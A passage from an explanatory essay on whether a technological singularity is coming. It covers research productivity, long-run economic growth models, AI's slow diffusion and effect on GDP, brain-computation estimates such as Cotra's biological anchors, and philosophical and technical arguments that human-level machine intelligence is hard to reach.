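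Under Moore's law, the density of chips grew at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every two years. But each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the resulting decline in research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep the same pace. A graph of transistor counts is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and doesn't show this growing effort.

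Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. Nintil, a science and technology blog, notes that Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that exponential growth is a strange standard to hold researchers to. After 25 doublings since the early 1970s, chips were about 32 million times denser, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. If that takes about 25 times as many researchers, then research productivity, measured as the density each researcher adds, has risen more than a millionfold.

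The objection is fair about the word "harder", but the trend claim is about percentage growth, and Kurzweil argued that better tools make the next improvement come faster. According to the evidence from Bloom and colleagues, the easy improvements have run out faster than better tools could compensate, and companies have made up the difference by hiring more researchers. Kurzweil included rising investment in his theory, but a trend that depends on an ever-larger research workforce can slow down when firms run out of money or people, unless machines do more of the research.

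### Growth since the Stone Age

The best economic evidence for acceleration covers much longer periods. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer started from two assumptions. More people produce more inventions, since anyone can copy an idea once somebody has had it. And for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. The growth rate of the population is then proportional to its size, P:

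dP/dt = k·P²

This is hyperbolic growth, the kind von Foerster fitted to world population in 1960. Kremer found that population growth rose with population for most of human history. He also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size.

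The economist Robin Hanson saw a series of separate periods of exponential growth in similar data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he estimated that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years under farming. Since industrialization it has doubled roughly every 15 years. The two transitions sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 60. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. That would be a singularity, but Hanson had only two earlier jumps to go on, and they don't establish when another would happen.

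The data for early periods are very weak. There are no censuses from 10,000 BC, and population growth was then so close to zero that a modest error in one population estimate can change the estimated growth rate severalfold. The income figures are worse, because Bradford DeLong's long-run series of world output, which Hanson used, infers early incomes partly from population growth. The series is therefore not an independent check on theories that link the two.

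The pattern also broke down within living memory, as von Foerster's equation did. Families had fewer children as they became richer, so more technology stopped producing more potential inventors, and the feedback in Kremer's model weakened. This history shows that growth can speed up enormously, which is good evidence against treating today's 2 or 3 percent as a natural limit, but it doesn't show that acceleration continues by itself.

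### Why inventions take so long to matter

Even a very good invention changes little until people reorganize their work around it. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products, and the slower changes in organizations and laws that follow. Companies can release a better model every few months, but hospitals, courts and factories change more slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

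Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after they redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. In Faster, Please!'s *The business of AI*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar compares today's AI assistants to light bulbs in the workshop, and says getting to the equivalent of the moving assembly line takes far more work.

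Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a survey in which about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown since then, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Software should be one of the easiest places for AI to spread, since developers already work on computers. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. A plausible explanation is that writing code was only one of the slow steps, and people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users.

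The same thing can happen across a whole economy. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the US and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent. Even if machines did all that work for free and the workers moved elsewhere, the rest of the economy would grow by only a quarter. This assumes that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality, which may well be true of today's systems but would be false for machines that could do everything people do.

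In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argued that people are already adopting AI unusually fast, and that a company could use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. Later that year the two sides wrote a joint essay in which they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of general machine intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal. The argument from slow diffusion is therefore much stronger against the trend claim than against the runaway claim.

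Quiggin made a more everyday case for slow change. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, in which he complained that the book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather. One of the review's original readers pointed out that publishing contracts were to blame, since a publisher could have sent the text over the Internet in minutes. The delay is an example of an institution slowing the use of a technology that already works.

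In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, deBoer notes that about 100 of every 1,000 American infants died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970, and slightly fewer than 6 today. He concludes that most of the progress came before the digital age. He is right if progress is measured in lives saved per thousand births, but in percentage terms the death rate has fallen at about the same pace before and since 1970, by about 2.3 percent a year. That decline has slowed to roughly 1 percent a year over the last thirty years. None of these figures shows daily life improving nearly as fast as computing.

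### AI in the national accounts

AI now visibly affects the economy, but so far mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent because roughly three-quarters of it went on imports. Including the stock market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brought the total effect to about 0.6 percent.

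Imports explain why published estimates differ so much. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, economists credited AI investment with anything from 92 percent of US growth in 2025 to none of it. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* reports an estimate that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 points once imports are subtracted.

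None of these numbers measures what AI does for the people who use it. Spending the same money on pyramids would also raise GDP during construction. The trend claim depends on whether AI lets people produce more, which Furman's estimate leaves out. He sees signs of higher productivity "if you squint". He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that US labor productivity had grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total over that period (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He expects growth of around 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more skeptical and calculates that productivity fell in 2026 after accounting for capital. Carollo and colleagues also find only a small effect, and think the recent improvement mostly began before generative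 AI spread, but they expect the eventual effect to be large and lasting.

These statistics may lag behind AI's effects. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well. He says some firms have hired many people to work out how to use it without yet producing more, so their measured productivity falls before it rises. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, and it means weak productivity figures now are compatible with strong ones in a few years.

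Statistics also miss some benefits entirely, because GDP counts a free service at its price of zero. Nordhaus tried to estimate how much growth the statistics miss, but his working paper contains two arithmetic mistakes. Consumer purchases of information technology were about 2.5 percent of GDP. If official figures understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would understate total growth by 0.25 points, not the 0.025 he printed. He also put the unmeasured value of free Internet use in 2015 at about $135 billion, but his stated assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 0.1 points of growth a year since 1995. The corrected total of about a third of a point is substantial next to productivity growth of 1.3 percent, but far from explosive growth. Earlier statisticians also missed much of the value of antibiotics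 and indoor plumbing, so the correction does not necessarily show that recent progress is faster than earlier progress.

Spending on computing gives an earlier signal. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about fifteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, while computing per dollar roughly tripled. At face value, this implies a price elasticity of demand far above one. But much of the money is a bet on future customers, and AI systems also became more useful over that period, so the lower price cannot explain all of the increase. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, asks whether demand from those customers will grow fast enough to pay for the data centers. He thinks it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but adds that no one can tell for sure.

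## Comparing computers with the human brain

The falling price of computing does not show how much computing an intelligent machine would need. Kurzweil and others tried to estimate this from how much computing the human brain does, then asked when a machine would match it. Their estimates differ by large factors, but computing improves fast enough to make up most of these differences within a decade or two.

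### Counting the brain's operations

Kurzweil assumed that most of the brain's calculation happens at the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by an average of 10^3 connections each, and by 200 calculations a second per connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He considered this figure conservatively high.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had long written vision programs for robots, so he based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) treats the retina as a detector of edges and motion that handles about ten images a second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or 10^9, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times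 as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions a second, 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure.

Moravec found some support for his estimate of the brain's computing power in chess, where machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of that power. He thought it plausible that the champion Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

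Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on the question for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he gave most weight to a count like Kurzweil's, but with different numbers. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, called synapses, and he thought a neuron typically fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Kurzweil's figure falls inside this range because his very high rate per connection roughly offsets his lower numbers of connections and operations per signal.

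Carlsmith objected that the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence, since the networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's task requires.

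Overall, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He was estimating what is sufficient, and compared the problem to planning a bridge when you can study only one existing bridge. You can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

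Opinion was about as divided thirty years earlier. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop on building a machine that thinks, held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Participants generally agreed that minds could exist outside biology, but disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, which could put those computers short by a factor of 10 billion. The majority agreed with Moravec that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away. The fastest machines then performed very roughly 10^11 operations a second, so the two minority views imply about 10^14 and 10^21 for the brain. Carlsmith's best guess and his pessimistic figure are almost as far apart.

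### When machines passed the estimates

Kurzweil wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. An error of a factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every year, as he reported in 2001, that error moves the date by ten years. At the recent pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, it moves the date by about 17 years. The two minority estimates from 1992 differ by seven orders of magnitude, or about 40 years at that pace.

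The table compares the estimates with real machines. The last two columns use the figures given earlier for the average AI chip, 8.8 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000 at the start of 2026 and growth of 49 percent a year.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | First supercomputer to reach it | Cost in AI chips, start of 2026 | Approximate year when $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
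| Moravec | 10^14 | 2005 | $1,100 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 2008 | $11,000 | 2032 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 2013 | $230,000 | 2040 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10^17 | 2018 | $1.1 million | 2044 |
| Carlsmith, pessimistic figure | 10^21 | none | $11 billion | 2067 |

The comparison is loose, because an instruction, a "calculation" and an arithmetic operation are different units, and the prices exclude memory and other hardware around the chip. Still, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, and by his own measure he did well. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach his figure by 2010, three years too early, but he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023, which now looks about 17 years too early.

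A large company could reach even the pessimistic figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so OpenAI's chips together could in principle exceed 10^21, although they do not work as a single machine.

No thinking machine appeared when hardware passed these levels. In 2008 a supercomputer reached the speed that Carlsmith considers probably enough, but nobody knew how to write a program that would make it think. Vinge had expected hardware to be well ahead of the brain before the software was ready.

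This is partly because training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, which played about 5 million games of Go while learning. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The supercomputer of 2008 would have needed about 16,000 years to do the same number.

Hardware therefore mattered more than some early researchers thought. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, considered existing computers sufficient. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly estimated at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". AI researchers' computers then ran about a million instructions a second. At one operation per instruction, training Grok 4 on one of them would take over a thousand times the age of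 the universe. McCarthy could have replied that a good enough idea would make most of that training unnecessary. Estimates of the brain's computing power don't rule this out, because they only show how much computing is enough.

Suitable hardware also existed long before the methods to use it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Once people had a use for such chips in AI, the world's AI computing capacity grew about a thousandfold in roughly four years.

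### Copying the brain's design

Since hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", Kurzweil preferred to copy the software from the brain. Researchers could begin by freezing a dead brain and imaging it in very thin slices. Meanwhile, scanners outside the skull would become precise enough for living brains. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection from close up. He expected researchers to be able to map all the relevant details of a human brain by the third decade of the century.

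Kurzweil argued that engineers would not have to copy each connection in the brain. He estimated that a full record of one brain would take up thousands of trillions of bytes, but that the genome, with its repetitions removed, specifies the brain's initial design in about 100 million bytes. Because the same patterns repeat throughout a region, engineers could work out a pattern once and reuse it. His example was Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time.

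Brain mapping has advanced a great deal, though much more slowly than this. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain is about 1.5 million times as large as that sample by volume. Both projects used thin slices of dead tissue, and the robots in the capillaries are still hypothetical.

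In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain from its wiring, using a very simple equation for each neuron, and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines behavior, such as how strong each connection is and how chemical signals change it. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons, and nearly forty years later they still could not simulate everything the worm does.

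Kurzweil described another route, which he presented as less compelling. Engineers could train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature. AI companies later did something close to this, and they needed hardly any knowledge of the brain's wiring. The slow progress of brain scanning has therefore not held AI back much. Companies did not take the scanning route, and the objection that the brain gets harder to understand as research advances applies mainly to that route.

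### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to improve the argument by estimating how much computing it takes to train an AI system. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is about "transformative" AI, which could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. She based six estimates, or "anchors", on biology.

Cotra's lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because current methods learn much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She then raised the median to about 10^28, since companies would probably have built such a system already if much less computation were enough.

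The evolution anchor covers all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Cotra multiplied the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at a time, and by 10^4 operations a second for each, about as many as she assumed for a tiny worm:

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations

Three other anchors assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a brain, and use the formula

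training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, about 10^16. H is the horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience the network needs before it gets useful feedback. The last term is the number of rounds of feedback the network needs, which grows with P, the number of adjustable values in the network. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, Cotra's median of 10^38 corresponds to about 3 × 10^14 rounds. The genome anchor also uses a long horizon, but assumes only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes.

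| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Multiple of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 20 |
| Network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 6 million |
| Network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60 million |
| Network, horizon of hours to years | 10^38 | 15% | 200 billion |
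| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 200 trillion |

She gave the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Training runs had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 operations by 2022, when Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24, according to an AI safety textbook from the French center CeSIA. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10^25. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this partly to competition, because refining a smaller model was quicker.

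Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. If each chip sustained between 4 × 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second, training took between about 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations. That is still less than the adjusted lifetime anchor and far less than the other anchors.

The anchors assume the methods of 2020, so they don't show that transformative AI is far away. Better methods reduce the computation required, and Cotra's forecast went most wrong in estimating how quickly methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, puts her median date in the 2050s. She assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent. Her figure came mainly from a study of image classifiers,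 and she warned that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. When John Crox put newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Nearly all of the improvement in the forecast came from a better estimate of how fast researchers find new methods, and none came from neuroscience.

### Limits and dates

Comparisons with the brain are most useful for answering the claim that intelligence requires an impossible amount of hardware. The brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith calculated that an ideal computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary arithmetic operations a second, because erasing information uses a minimum amount of energy. Most other estimates of what it would take to match a brain are far lower, although Carlsmith's figure is not a strict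 limit because neurons may not work like ordinary computers.

The evolution anchor is a less reliable upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it includes the computing needed to simulate animals' brains but not their environment. However, engineers can choose smaller populations and clearer goals than evolution had. Cotra noted that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used less computing in training than she estimates for one second of evolution.

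None of these comparisons sets a useful minimum, so they cannot give a date. The date depends on when somebody finds a method that works with the hardware available, and it may be a method that nobody included in the calculation. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends Cotra's framework on his blog Cold Takes but says it "acts as if" people will develop AI in one particular way, which they almost certainly won't.

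Karnofsky still thought that abundant computing made success this century more likely, because companies would have strong incentives and several decades to solve the remaining problems. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that money and time will be enough to produce the missing ideas.

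## Arguments that human-level machine intelligence is hard to reach

Some people argue that even with enough hardware, nobody will find the software for human-level machine intelligence, or at least not for a very long time. Their arguments count against a singularity only if they show that machines will fail to do the full range of human intellectual work. Showing that machines would do this work without thinking or feeling anything isn't enough, because a machine that designs better chips would change the world whether or not it has a mind.

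### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an attack on Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps, which come down to these:

- Human-level machine intelligence needs software as well as hardware.
- To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
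- Each of these requires scientific understanding that is growing too slowly to be ready by 2045.

Allen and Greaves thought that a "complexity brake" slows understanding, because the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that the task is "getting harder as we learn more". *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which they supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" but would be "a very long time coming".

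The brake that Allen and Greaves describe would slow progress without necessarily stopping it. Chip designers faced a similar problem. Each doubling took far more researchers than the last, and the industry kept up its pace by hiring them. Allen and Greaves therefore also need to show that effort will not grow fast enough to compensate. AI Impacts objects that they describe progress only in qualitative terms, which can't establish that human-level machine intelligence will not arrive by a particular date.

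Kurzweil replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and appeared not to have read his 2005 book. He repeated his argument that the genome describes the brain's design very briefly, this time putting the description at about 25 million bytes after compression. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Better processors made solving it about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it a further 43,000 or so times faster.

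The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a short description can be very hard to understand. A program of a few lines can produce behavior that nobody can predict without running it. The planning example is real progress, but mathematicians could already state that problem exactly, which nobody could do for general intelligence.

Kurzweil's best point was about Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* earlier that year. Allen and Greaves said scientists had assembled its knowledge piece by piece. Kurzweil replied that Watson had picked up most of it by reading encyclopedias and other documents. If a machine can learn what it needs to know, its designers do not have to understand that knowledge first.

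AI has since developed in that direction. The engineers who build a large language model understand the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the model predicts text better. But they do not write the resulting skills into the model, and nobody can fully explain how it produces a given answer. Allen and Greaves considered the possibility of building intelligence from scratch, but they expected the complexity brake to apply there too. Engineers have nevertheless made systems much more capable without first working out how they function internally.

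Allen's example of AI's limits was that even the best medical programs could not infer that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance. A commenter on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* guessed that by the time a machine could make that inference, strong AI would probably not be far off. Any current chatbot can make it. This shows that AI could acquire the missing common sense without first needing advances in neuroscience, though it does not prove that human-level machine intelligence is close.

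Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanners let people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Progress on simulating whole brains has been slow, and Allen's warning that a scan is of little use unless researchers know how the parts behave still looks right. But he was wrong to assume that every other route to human-level machine intelligence required the same knowledge. His date could still be right for a different reason, if learned systems stop improving before they can do everything people do.

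### Know-how and understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI in the 1960s, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that skilled people mostly act without following rules. An experienced driver does not work through a list of instructions before changing lanes, and usually couldn't write one. Dreyfus said that computers can only apply explicit rules to explicit facts, and so would never have this kind of know-how.

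If Dreyfus were right, machines would perform too badly to reach human-level intelligence in the sense that matters here. He was largely right about the programs of his day, whose programmers tried to write down common sense one fact at a time. But Alan Turing had already answered the general argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", from laws of behavior, such as the physical laws that govern a driver's body. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behavior. Similarly, a trained neural network follows exact arithmetic at every step, but nobody has given it rules for recognizing a face or continuing a joke.

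Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously, but he still doubted that they would generalize as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. How far they can learn without these is an empirical question that the argument about rules does not settle.

John Searle's objection, from 1980, is of another kind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, the man matches the symbols against the rulebook, and he passes out answers that a native speaker would find perfectly sensible. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man runs the program and understands nothing:

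- Programs work only on the form of symbols.
- Minds grasp what symbols mean.
- Form alone does not produce meaning.
- So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The usual reply, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others defended, is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. A post on the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list, applies this reply to language models and compares the man to a single neuron, which doesn't understand anything either. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

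Philosophers have not settled whether Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, but a forecast of the singularity doesn't depend on the answer. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were about chip design or cancer, the room would produce excellent chips and treatments, and enough such rooms could set off an intelligence explosion without anyone inside them understanding a word. His argument does matter a great deal for whether machines could have minds or deserve moral concern.

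### Gödel and the limits of proof

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, does deny that machines can match human performance, at least in mathematics. His books *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) develop an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas made in 1961. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's version at length in order to argue against it. The argument rests on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving statements:

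- Any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system".
- The system can't prove this sentence, so the sentence is true.
- A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a truth it can't prove.
- A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
- So no computer can do everything a human mathematician can.

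The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. The sentence is true only if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. A mathematician who doesn't know whether the system is consistent can see only that the sentence is true *if* it is, and the system can prove that much itself. People may feel sure that a simple system is consistent, but a system that captured all the reasoning of a capable AI would fill a library, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent.

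People have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." It is true, and everyone else can say so, but Lucas can't without contradicting himself. This does not make Lucas less intelligent than his readers. Human mathematicians also make mistakes and correct them, so we have no good reason to treat them as consistent formal systems, or to demand that a useful machine be one.

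Penrose also suggested that quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons let the brain do something no computer can. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview with the magazine h+, Kurzweil rejected this because "we don't see any quantum computing in the brain". Even if Penrose were right, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics. If he were right only about Gödel sentences, it would make little practical difference, because no known task in science or engineering requires seeing that one's own Gödel sentence is true. Machines have meanwhile proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

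*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) derives another limit from the same area of logic. It shows that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has general intelligence, and concludes that a machine could not certify its own. It also argues that any self-improvement scheme that relies on such a certificate must fail. But the result doesn't limit how well a machine can perform, and engineers don't need a test that works on every possible program. They can find out whether a particular system can do the work by trying it, as employers do with people.

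### Models of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping recent claim that human-level machine intelligence is impossible in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which defends the thesis of their earlier book. Although they are strict materialists, they argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, that human intelligence comes from a complex system nobody can model adequately, and that no computer, however fast, will therefore reproduce what that system does.

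Their formal argument uses the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Many processes are not ergodic. One example, which they borrow from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the average across all possible outcomes is about 130 times the starting sum, while the typical player has half a percent of that sum left.

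Machine learning usually assumes that a system will meet the same mixture of cases in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the mixture keeps changing, and good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future. They are right, and this should concern anyone who sells an AI system for open-ended work.

Non-ergodicity alone doesn't mean that machines must fail, because a program can act well in a non-ergodic process without predicting its course. The gamble is non-ergodic, and a one-line calculation shows how to profit from it. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss, which comes to growth of about 0.6 percent a round. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably say that such a simple example doesn't generalize to real complex systems.

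The authors write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. But a brain is a finite physical object that has seen a limited number of situations and has no accurate model of society or the weather. If it can cope anyway, coping does not require a complete model of the environment. The authors would need to show that no program can cope in a comparable way, and the definition of ergodicity doesn't show that.

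Skeptics have good answers to two arguments that human-level machine intelligence must be achievable. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The theorem guarantees that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them. The second relies on the principle that a computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Such a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. However, these answers rule out only two ways of guaranteeing success, and a machine would not need to copy a human particle by particle to do human work.

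Landgrebe and Smith also make the testable prediction that machines will not cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material. But AI systems now produce proofs of previously unproved theorems, and each such proof is a sequence of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith also spend several pages on flaws in the standard tests of AI, but they admit that a bad test does not show that an ability is missing.

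### A theorem about learning from people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer something more precise. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program with human-like behavior exists. They then set out to prove that nobody can find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Situations are strings of n binary digits. The programs she looks for can be at most K digits long. For each situation s, some set of behaviors B_s counts as human-like, out of all possible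 behaviors B. Her learning method has to produce, with some reasonable probability, a program A for which

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as the situation length n grows, though no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. The required success rate can therefore be very low. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and for situations 1,000 digits long, a success rate of 1.1 percent could be enough.

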